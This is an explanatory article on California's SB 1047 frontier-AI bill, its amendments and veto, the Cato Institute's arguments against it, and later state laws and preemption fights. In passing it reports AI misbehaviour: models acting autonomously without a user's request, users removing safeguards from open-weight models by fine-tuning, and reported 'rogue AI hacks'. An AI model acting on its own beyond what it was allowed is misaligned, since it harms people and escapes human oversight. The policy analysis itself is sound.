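# The Cato Institute's opposition to California's SB 1047

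## What did SB 1047 require, and how did it change?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

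The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, was among the bill's critics, and Jennifer Huddleston was the most prominent of its technology policy scholars who opposed it. Her Cato Institute staff page, *Jennifer Huddleston*, lists her as a senior fellow in technology policy who works on AI, antitrust, online speech and data privacy, with a particular interest in how technology and the administrative state affect each other. Her Silicon Flatirons biography, also titled *Jennifer Huddleston*, lists earlier posts at NetChoice (a trade association of internet companies), the American Action Forum and the Mercatus Center, and an adjunct professorship at George Mason University's law school.

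LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill these scholars criticised, from between February and September 2024, and press accounts often mix them up. The last is the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which went to the governor on 9 September.

### Which models and which harms

Almost every duty in the final text depended on whether a developer was training a "covered model". Under the main test, a model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer had to reasonably assess the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could change the threshold for operations but not the $100 million threshold, which would rise only with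 inflation.

A model could also qualify through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model. Merely building a product on another company's model did not make a company a developer under the bill.

The harms were narrow too. A "critical harm" meant one of the following:

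- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that caused mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The definition left out harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also left out harms from a covered model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

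### A developer's duties, in order

Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its safeguards, its testing procedure and when it would shut the model down. Senior staff had to be accountable for carrying out the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, send that copy to California's Attorney General, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

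Before training, the developer also had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model itself and all derivatives (copies or modified versions) that the developer controlled. Developers of open-source models publish the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone may download, modify and redistribute them. A developer cannot shut down a copy running on someone else's machine, and the final text did not require this because it covered only copies the developer controlled.

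Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill did not ban open release as such. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the campaign for the bill, said developers could open-source any covered model after safety testing and a reasonable determination about its risks. The open-source dispute was mainly about whether a developer could make that determination for weights it could not take back once released.

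The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General within 30 days of a model's first release and every year after that. From 1 January 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the audit report.

The developer had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Safety incidents were those that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own without a user's request.

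The bill also barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a breach of the safety duties or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from retaliating against those who did. The same rules covered contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks. Developers had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report.

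SB 1047 also required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who were buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether those customers meant to train one.

### Enforcement and penalties

The Attorney General would enforce the bill by suing. For a first violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The maximum for later violations was 30 percent. If that computing power cost $150 million, the maximum penalty would be $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, and a developer could not use a contract to shift its liability to customers.

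Cluster operators and auditors faced much smaller penalties, starting at a maximum of $50,000, and these did not depend on any harm.

### From February to August

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to determine, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that made this determination was exempt from most of the other duties for that model. In April the California Legislature renamed this a "limited duty exemption", and in May the Senate passed the bill with the exemption included.

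| Provision | February, as introduced | May, as passed by the Senate | August, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance; no dollar figure | Over 10^26 operations, or enough compute to expect performance matching a 2024 model of that size; no dollar figure | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capability to escape most duties; otherwise a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" | Same | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
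| Perjury | Safety determination certified under penalty of perjury | Exemption certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| Main civil penalty | Up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labour (March text); no harm needed | Same | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost; only after harm or with an imminent threat |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Same | No such division; reports go to the Attorney General |
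| Fine-tuned copies | Always derivatives of the original, however much others spend | Same | New covered model at 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |

The penalty figures in the first column come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill's 20 March version.

Some of the changes came before August. The California Legislature's amendments of 5 June introduced the $100 million threshold and removed the performance test. As training methods improved, that test could have covered ever cheaper models, because a later model might match a large 2024 model with far less computing power. The amendments also replaced "reasonably exclude" with "reasonable assurance" in the exemption, and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

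The fine-tuning rule went through three versions. Under the June amendments, a copy stopped being a derivative once somebody fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original training compute. A California State Assembly analysis of 18 June then described a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations, with no dollar figure, and the August amendments added the $10 million condition. Other changes made the bill stricter. The June analysis showed that the limited duty exemption had been removed, so every covered model would carry the full set of duties, and that annual audits would start in 2028. The final text brought the audits forward to 2026.

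Two of the August changes were also more limited than they sound. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, but the Government Operations Agency would still write rules on compute thresholds and audits, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Under the May text, a court could impose the main penalty without harm or an imminent threat, but could order preventive relief only in response to one of them. The August text required harm or an imminent threat for the main penalty, but no longer for seeking an injunction.

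The new standard of care was the most far-reaching change. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary measure of negligence in American law, and it compares a developer's conduct with what a sensible developer would have done. Under the final text, courts would consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

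### An example under the final text

Suppose a lab spends $150 million on computing power to train a model, uses more than 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. One firm then spends $2 million fine-tuning the model, and another spends $12 million.

The lab is the developer of a covered model, so it must meet all the requirements described above. Because anyone can modify the weights, its testing procedure must also assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

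The $2 million firm is not a developer and has none of a developer's duties. The lab's duties for that firm's version are less clear. The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so under a literal reading this version is neither a covered model nor a derivative. That looks like a drafting error. Even so, the lab would still have had to test for the effects of fine-tuning, and could not have released the original if there was an unreasonable risk that it would materially enable a critical harm.

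The firm's $12 million in spending does not by itself make its version a new covered model. The fine-tuning must also have used at least 3×10^25 operations. If it did, the firm is a developer in its own right, with its own protocol, audits and reports. If it used fewer, the firm's version is a derivative. The firm then has no developer's duties, and the lab's duty to take reasonable care over derivatives covers the firm's version.

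Spending $12 million may not be enough to meet the compute condition. If both companies pay the same price per operation, $12 million buys 8 percent of the lab's training compute. For 8 percent to reach 3×10^25, the lab must have used at least 3.75×10^26 operations, nearly four times the minimum for a covered model. If the lab used just over 10^26 operations, the firm's money buys about 8×10^24, roughly a quarter of what the rule requires.

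Summaries of the bill often misstate the test for fine-tuned models. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the test for fine-tuners as a cost of $10 million or more and omits the compute condition. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, wrote that a fine-tuned derivative needed "at least" 3×10^25 operations, but the official text reads "not exceeding".

### Votes and veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. That version included the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division but had no dollar threshold. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16. It then returned to the Senate, which agreed to the amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to the action log in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown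 even though most of the amendments had narrowed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting to the way it selected which models to cover.

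## Why did Cato's scholars expect the bill to chill innovation and open-source AI?

In November 2023, before SB 1047 existed, Jennifer Huddleston described a "light touch" approach to AI regulation in a Cato Institute post. President Biden had recently signed an executive order on AI, and Britain had just hosted a summit on AI safety. Huddleston wrote that much of the debate presumed AI was inherently dangerous and needed government intervention. She preferred the approach American policymakers took to the internet in the 1990s, when they left it free unless somebody could show that regulation was necessary.

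Huddleston's preferred default is what policy writers call permissionless innovation, under which people may release new technology freely and the law responds to demonstrated harms. Precautionary regulation requires developers to guard against possible harms before any occur. Huddleston associates precaution with Europe. In July 2023 she told PYMNTS, a payments news site, that European innovators need a kind of government permission before they start, while American ones release their products and let the market decide.

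Her post set out four principles for a light touch:

1. Policymakers should find out what existing law covers before they write new rules. It already deals with much fraud and discrimination, and it should pursue the person who misuses AI, not the technology. The review should also look for rules to relax, for example through sandboxes (trial programmes that lift some requirements) in health care and finance.
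2. Any federal framework should prevent a patchwork of state laws by overriding some of them, while leaving states to decide matters such as their own use of AI.
3. Education should come before regulation. Society learned to judge photographs and video, and Huddleston expected better AI and media literacy to help people do the same with deepfakes.
4. Government should set clear limits on its own use of AI where civil liberties are at stake, as in law enforcement, and otherwise remove barriers that keep agencies from using it.

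Huddleston was mostly thinking of fraud, discrimination and misinformation. These harms are unlike the weapons and infrastructure attacks covered by SB 1047, and media literacy would not protect people from a pathogen. Her first principle applies better to the bill, because she allowed that a review might find significant harms that existing law does not address. A supporter of SB 1047 could accept that test and argue that the bill met it.

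### What Cato authors wrote about the bill

Cato's scholars wrote little about SB 1047 itself. The main text is Huddleston's *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, which Reason, a libertarian magazine, published on 7 June 2024. She never gives the bill's number, but her "new California bill" is almost certainly SB 1047, given the date and her concern with large language models and other foundational models. In two sentences, she predicts that a costly compliance regime would deter innovation, leave AI development to the largest companies, and divert money from improving products.

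The legislature had added the $100 million threshold only two days earlier, and the article does not reflect it. Huddleston was probably describing the version the Senate passed in May.

Cato's blog, Cato at Liberty, also ran a post called *Words to Fear*, subtitled "I'm From the State Government, and I'm Here to Help with AI Risk". The Pelican Institute, a Louisiana think tank, recommends the post at the end of a 2024 article on Colorado's AI law but gives no author or date. The subtitle plays on a Ronald Reagan joke about government help and is plainly hostile to state rules on AI risk. It does not establish that the post discussed SB 1047, so it is weak evidence of Cato's view of the bill.

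David Inserra's briefing paper *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024) develops the reasoning behind Huddleston's short article, though it does not mention SB 1047. Cato, where Inserra is the fellow for free expression and technology, published it on 16 July, while the bill was before the Assembly. It mainly criticizes Biden's executive order, a licensing plan by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and European regulation, and gives state and local laws one general paragraph. Inserra would presume most AI applications "innocent until proven guilty" and rely on existing law, competition, voluntary codes and third-party certification.

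In June 2025, after the veto, Cato published *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* by Joshua Levine, who worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. Levine (2025) mentions SB 1047 in a single sentence, about opposition from people in technology who feared that complex rules would favour large firms. His paper and Inserra's both carry a notice that the views are the author's and not Cato's.

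Huddleston and Inserra wrote before the August amendments, and Levine, who wrote after them, does not discuss them. Testing Cato's case therefore means applying general arguments to amended provisions that none of the three analyzed.

### Speculative harms

Regulation costs money as soon as it takes effect, while an AI catastrophe may never happen. Huddleston (2023), in *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston*, urged senators to consider the impact of regulation as well as the risks of AI. Inserra goes further, calling the fear of AI a moral panic and opposing precautionary rules that would stifle its development "without clear proof of their risk of harm". In *Reason*, a writer from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that lawmakers could protect anyone from the unforeseen harms of a technology they did not understand.

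Wiener thought governments had made this mistake with technology before. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he told TechCrunch, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Newsom agreed even as he vetoed the bill, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, made a more cautious case in Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, the first half of a two-part defence of the bill. He suspected the fears would prove overblown, but supported the bill anyway because the uncertainty was great, the possible losses were enormous and the precautions seemed reasonable. Inserra's demand for clear proof does not refute this argument. If only a disaster counts as proof, legislators will always act too late to prevent the first one. The demand is much more reasonable if test results count, but that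 requires somebody to run the tests.

Inserra also makes exceptions, writing that companies should certainly stop their models from producing malware or instructions for bioweapons. Both are close to harms that SB 1047 listed. But he was describing what companies should do, so on these dangers, at least, his disagreement with Wiener would have been about whether the law should require them to do it.

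Levine describes the precautionary principle as prohibiting innovations until somebody has demonstrated their safety. The bill's February text came fairly close to that, since developers had to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities to escape most of its duties. The August text required reasonable care rather than a licence or proof of safety. Its duties to plan and test were still precautionary, since they applied before any harm occurred. The main civil penalty was less so, because a court could impose it only after harm or when there was an imminent threat.

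Supporters also said that the bill asked for little new. According to an account of the debate by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, it wrote into law voluntary commitments that most developers had already made at the White House in 2023 and the Seoul summit in 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which helped draft the bill, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm. In his view, a developer whose model caused a catastrophe could be sued for negligence even without SB 1047.

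That makes the standard look moderate, but it also supports Huddleston's argument, because her first principle counts against passing another statute if existing law already covers the harm. The best reply is that negligence suits usually follow an injury, while SB 1047 would have required published protocols and outside audits and let the Attorney General seek an injunction before anyone was hurt.

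Events have since weakened the charge that the bill's risks were speculative, at least for cyberattacks. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53, the narrower law Newsom signed in 2025, did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake.

A hack can be far less serious than a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it. A gap in SB 53 also does not show that SB 1047's protocols, audits and duty of care would have prevented the incident.

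### Compliance costs and the largest firms

Huddleston's claim that only the largest companies could bear the costs rests on the familiar argument that lawyers, auditors and paperwork cost a small firm nearly as much as a big one, and so take a larger share of its budget. Inserra added that big companies often accept rules they can manage because the same rules keep competitors out, which economists call rent-seeking. He also worried about speech, because fewer new entrants would mean fewer models with different views on what people may say.

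The argument is stronger against the version of the bill Huddleston probably read than against the one the legislature passed. The May text had no dollar threshold, so it could have covered smaller firms as computing became cheaper. The final text included a threshold, which would have prevented this from happening in the same way.

The second part of Accountable AI's *SB 1047* objects that many critics ignored the bill's dollar thresholds, and Werbach notes that $100 million is a lot of money even in Silicon Valley. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the requirements "not onerous", partly because of those thresholds. According to 80,000 Hours, no existing model met the size test in August 2024.

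Werbach also reports Wiener's claim that the bill only required the major labs to do what they were already doing. If that was true, the bill would have added little to those labs' costs. But a newcomer without a safety team would have had to build one, so Huddleston's argument still has some merit for newcomers.

If the protocol, audits and reports cost a developer $5 million a year, they would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.5 percent to a $1 billion run. These figures are hypothetical and show only that a fixed cost could still favour the biggest of the developers the bill covered. The maximum penalties, however, rose with the cost of training. A company that can spend $100 million on computing power for one model is also very different from the struggling startup usually cited in this argument.

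Inserra's account also does not fully match who supported and opposed the bill. Calvin said that Google and the technology trade association TechNet opposed it, while two AI startups, Imbue and Notion, supported it. This does not refute Huddleston, because a large company can oppose a law that would hurt its rivals more, but it makes it harder to present SB 1047 as a barrier that the incumbents wanted.

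Cato's authors also point to Europe as a warning. Levine notes that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology firms are American and only 3 are European, and that American startups received 165 percent more venture capital than EU startups in 2023. He calls European regulation "a key culprit". These comparisons cannot separate the effects of regulation from those of capital markets, language or the size of the home market. Much of his case also concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which applies to businesses of every size that handle personal data, whereas SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of developers.

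Werbach conceded that because AI safety practice keeps changing, a developer acting in good faith might not know exactly what reasonable care required. He thought the standard's flexibility made up for this. But a company deciding whether to release a model might prefer a clear rule, even a strict one, and there is no data on how courts would have applied the bill's four factors.

The $100 million threshold protected small firms, but *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, points out that cheaper training makes a model less likely to reach the threshold and so more likely to escape the law. Better training methods could also produce dangerous capabilities with fewer than 10^26 operations. The performance test that the legislature dropped in June had guarded against this. Werbach wrote that the dollar threshold could be adjusted over time, but under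 the final text it would have risen only with inflation. The legislature had made Huddleston's objection much weaker, but it had also given people worried about cheap, dangerous models more reason to object.

### Liability for derivatives and open release

Other opponents of SB 1047 made the open-source argument against it in detail, but Cato's scholars did not. Huddleston's article does not mention open-source models. Levine mentions open-source developers once, as people who lose out when large companies capture a regulator.

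Dean Ball, then at the Hoover Institution, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the bill as introduced in February would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". A June coalition letter hosted by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) called the bill's mix of precaution and liability incompatible with open-source software. NetChoice, Huddleston's former employer, compared the liability to a tax on creating. On 21 August, after many revisions to the bill, Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) still predicted the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI".

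Cato's scholars reasoned that a company loses control over copies of its model once it publishes the weights. It cannot monitor how people use those copies, block abusive users or repair faulty safeguards, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. If the company may have to pay for what strangers do with the copies, publishing becomes riskier than selling access. A cautious company will then keep its best models closed, even though no law forbids publishing them.

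Some opponents added that no open-source developer could meet the shutdown requirement. The amendments addressed this by limiting the requirement to copies the developer controlled, and Calvin said that a letter against the bill by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li was wrong on this point. NetChoice also feared that a regulator could shut down a model on a whim and ruin the businesses built on it. Under the final text, the developer would have needed to be able to shut the model down, but the Attorney General would have had to go to court.

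Liability is harder to dismiss. Werbach wrote that Meta would be responsible for safety practices on a future Llama model large enough to qualify, "but not for versions run by others". That is correct for shutdown and too generous for the rest of the bill, because the duty to take reasonable care extended to derivatives. The summary by 80,000 Hours was less reassuring: the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned version unless somebody else had spent at least $10 million on it. (The apparent drafting error in the final text did not excuse that developer from testing for fine-tuning.)

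The $10 million rule therefore gave open developers little protection against the misuse they had most reason to fear, because someone who wants to strip a model's safeguards is unlikely to spend that much doing so. Werbach himself accepted that sophisticated users can remove safeguards, especially from models with open weights.

The bill would have made developers responsible for derivatives of their models, but a developer that had tested its model properly, considered what fine-tuning could do and found no unreasonable risk would have had a good defence if somebody later misused the weights. Pirate Wires wrote that the bill would hold developers liable for major crimes by third parties, but did not mention this defence. Liability also required that the harm be catastrophic and that the model had materially contributed to it.

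The bill would probably have been a modest deterrent to most open releases. The deterrent would have been strongest for a model that was safe behind a company's controls but dangerous once somebody removed them. The company could have sold access to such a model but might not have been able to publish its weights.

Whether that counts against the bill depends on how valuable open release is. Werbach thought that open models spread power beyond a few large labs and help safety research by letting more people take part. He also doubted that prohibiting open models would keep them from bad actors. He still found the bill's conditions reasonable. A critic who agrees with him about the benefits but expects harsh courts or timid companies could reasonably object to those conditions.

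## Why did Cato object to California setting the rules?

Huddleston's June 2024 article in Reason is mostly about why SB 1047's costs would have spread beyond California. She calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after the "Brussels Effect", the European Union's influence on how technology companies behave worldwide. In her view, California's strictest rules in effect become national policy, although only Californians elect the legislators who write them.

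### How a state rule becomes a national one

Huddleston points out that a state law can protect residents even when they are elsewhere, as California's data privacy law does, so a company cannot safely apply it only inside the state. A maker of self-driving cars can avoid California's rules by keeping its cars off the state's roads, but Huddleston thought that developers of large language models usually could not avoid a state in this way. A company that stays must either run different versions in different states or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Many follow the strictest rule because it is simpler and carries less legal risk. She says this happened after California passed its privacy law in 2018, and she expected it to happen again with AI.

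Her claim about withdrawal is too strong as a general rule. An online service can block most users in one place, and Levine wrote in his 2025 paper for Cato that the EU's AI Act was already dissuading leading developers from launching products in Europe. If companies will withhold products from a market that large, they could do the same in California.

The claim fits SB 1047 better than it fits AI products in general. A developer can limit a chatbot's legal notice to users in California, but it trains the underlying model once for everybody. It could not have protected only a Californian copy from theft or tested only that copy for dangerous abilities. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot keep them out of any state.

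For the same reason, though, the national cost of SB 1047 might have been little more than the cost of complying in California. A developer that had tested its model for California would not have needed to test it again for customers in Ohio. Costs would have multiplied only if other states had required different tests.

Huddleston also makes two complaints that are in tension. One is about a patchwork, where a company must satisfy conflicting state rules all at once. The other is about the Sacramento Effect, where one state's rules become the national standard. The more completely California sets the standard, the less of a patchwork there is. Huddleston recognizes this, and writes that a patchwork might be the "best-case scenario" and that a costly Californian regime was more likely. In later writing, she and other Cato authors mostly warned about the patchwork.

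### Which companies would the bill have reached?

SB 1047's final text defined a developer by what it had trained, regardless of where it had its headquarters. A state needs some connection with a company to enforce a law against it, but selling access to Californians would ordinarily have been enough. A lab in Texas with customers in San Francisco would therefore have had to comply, and a San Francisco lab could not have avoided the bill by moving its headquarters to Texas while keeping its Californian customers. Huddleston was right that the bill's reach came more from California's market than from the number of AI companies based there.

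She mentions that companies could challenge some such laws under the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that this power also limits state laws, even when Congress hasn't acted. Courts usually strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states. If a law treats all businesses alike, a challenger generally must show that its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

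SB 1047 would have been hard to defeat on either ground. It treated Californian developers and outsiders alike, and a court would have had to weigh its costs against the prevention of mass casualties. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the farms it affected were in other states. The Court ruled that a law's practical effects outside the state are not enough to make it invalid.

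A challenger could have tried to argue that the pork case was different. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a lab cannot train only part of a model under Californian law. In addition, the pork law regulated sales, while SB 1047 would have regulated training itself. But the pork producers lost even though they, too, had argued that they could not practically separate their supply.

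Critics of state AI laws disagree about what states may do when Congress has not passed a law. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), a paper from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to pass sweeping AI laws. Levine writes that without a federal law, states are free to regulate as they see fit. His summary leaves out the dormant commerce clause, but it is closer to how much freedom states have in practice. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no court had to decide the question for that bill.

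### Preemption and the laboratories of the states

Congress could settle the matter more reliably through preemption, which means replacing state law on a subject with federal law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail when the two conflict. Levine gives the example of several states passing contradictory laws on AI audits, which Congress could replace with a single standard. Preemption can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Only a ceiling would stop the Sacramento Effect, and Huddleston asks for one in her later comments on privacy law.

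This is an awkward request from a libertarian institution. Libertarians often favour leaving decisions to the states, because states that govern badly lose people and businesses to those that govern well. Huddleston grants in the *Reason* article that states can act faster than Congress and serve as "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis.

Her position is more consistent than it first looks, because competition between states works only if people can escape a bad law by leaving, and moving doesn't help a company if the law applies to it in all fifty states. But it is hard to say how far this reasoning extends. Most large businesses trade across state lines, and few libertarians would want Congress to take over every subject on which a big state influences national practice.

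Another free-market writer drew the opposite conclusion the same month. After a meeting of a congressional task force on AI, Harper (2024) wrote in *AI Regulation, Preemption, and Democracy* that the country needed to slow or stop the growth of federal power.

Cato also published a more hopeful view of the states in the winter 2024–25 issue of its magazine *Regulation*. The article covered SB 1047's veto and Colorado's 2024 law on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Like Cato, it suggests that fears about AI owe much to science fiction, but it ends with the hope that "the laboratories of the states" will help separate good policy from needless intervention. It also suggests that a working group of legislators from nearly thirty states could remedy the patchwork without Congress by writing a model law for others to adopt.

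Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Cato later appointed as an adjunct fellow (Cato Institute, 2026), has also written in favour of policy experiments. *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) looks for ways to run them within the limits that the federal system places on both the states and Washington.

Opponents of preemption also have arguments that do not depend on liking regulation:

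- **Experiment.** According to the Carnegie Endowment, opponents think trying different policies is worth more than uniformity while AI is changing so quickly. States also already regulate many of the fields where people use AI, such as policing and education.
- **Representation.** Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) warns that preemption would let AI companies lobby Washington while leaving state representatives powerless to act for their own constituents.
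- **Scope.** Nabil (2025), in *Three Issues with the Trump Administration's Proposed Preemption of State AI Laws*, accepts that the patchwork is a problem. But Nabil, who works at the free-market National Taxpayers Union, objects to barring states from fields they have long governed before anyone has worked out where national standards are necessary.

Nabil's objection is the hardest for Cato to answer because he starts from similar premises. Huddleston would let states keep their general laws and, as in her 2023 principles, govern their own use of AI. States would therefore keep many of the powers Nabil worries about, but they could not pass a new AI law on housing or health care.

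### The 2025 moratorium

By the spring of 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Levine's paper came out during that debate, on 10 June. He judges regulation by its opportunity cost, meaning what people give up because of it. In the short run, this is the cost of administering the rules and the output lost to them, and in the long run it is the products that never get built.

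Levine applies the idea to existing forecasts, from Goldman Sachs and others, that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years. That is the total benefit of AI, but the opportunity cost of a state law is only the part of the benefit that the law prevents. If AI would add 7 percent to output and a law blocked a hundredth of that gain, the loss would be 0.07 percent of output. That would still be a great deal of money, but Levine doesn't estimate what fraction a law would block. A full account would also subtract any harm that the law prevented.

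His figures on state legislation also make the patchwork look smaller than the total number of bills would suggest. More than 600 AI bills appeared in 2024, but fewer than 100 became law. By May of that year, 28 states had passed laws to study AI. Other laws dealt with sexual or election deepfakes. Levine considers laws regulating AI models the greatest threat, and names Colorado and Utah as the first states to pass them. He then praises Utah's law for clarifying existing law and offering companies relief from regulation. He also says it does not specifically regulate models, which leaves only Colorado with the sort of law he feared.

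The moratorium passed the House, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Opponents worried that Congress would stop the states from acting and then do nothing itself. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* gives the example of a Tennessee law protecting musicians from unauthorized AI copies of their voices, which might never have passed under the moratorium.

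The moratorium also faced a constitutional objection. Congress may regulate private conduct and override conflicting state laws, but it may not order state legislatures not to legislate. Just Security argued that the moratorium gave such an order, because it regulated no private conduct and no federal AI framework existed for it to protect. If that is right, Congress can preempt state law only by replacing it with a federal rule or right. A statute that gave developers a right to release models might satisfy the courts, but it would be even harder to pass than a moratorium.

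Huddleston still defended the moratorium in September 2025, when the Justice Department asked for examples of state laws that harm the national economy. She says in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information* that it would have given Congress time to debate AI policy before a costly patchwork of state laws developed. She wants decisions affecting interstate activity to come from Congress or properly authorized regulators, "not California or Texas". She also warns Congress against giving any agency broad power over AI and prefers narrow powers aimed at particular harms.

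She mentions SB 1047 only in an endnote, as an example of a state considering AI model regulation. Her figures all come from privacy law:

| Huddleston's figure | What it measures | Limits as evidence about SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 trillion by 2032 | A think tank's projection of the cost of state privacy laws | Made in January 2022, so it is a forecast |
| Over $55 billion | California's estimate of what its privacy law could initially cost companies | Covers a very large number of businesses, most of which do not train AI models |
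| Tens of thousands of dollars | Extra compliance cost for a small business with a website | No small business would have trained a model costing over $100 million |

The figures support her case for a national privacy law, but they are little help in estimating what a frontier AI law would cost, because such a law applies to very few companies.

Congress considered preemption again late in the year, as part of the annual defence bill. In a Cato Institute post from that period, the author, almost certainly Huddleston, counts more than 1,000 state AI bills and over 160 laws. The author points out that even friendly state rules can form a patchwork, since a company might need separate approval for each state's regulatory sandbox. The author recommends a statute over an executive order, because the next president can revoke an order, and cites as precedents the Internet Tax Freedom Act and Section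 230, which limits websites' liability for what users post.

House leaders left preemption out of the defence bill. Two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, opposed preemption, and Reason judged that a separate bill would not get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws. Another Cato Institute post called the order "a positive step", partly because it might revive the Commerce Clause as a limit on state technology laws, but repeated that it lacked the lasting power of legislation.

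The order had some effect in Colorado. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Justice Department intervened in a case against the state's AI law. Colorado's Attorney General agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked it fully three days later. By June, state lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement. Because Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, the case is weak evidence of how a court would rule if a state defended its law.

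### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while still encouraging innovation. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the New York law closely follows California's. Both require advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and both set up ways to report serious safety incidents.

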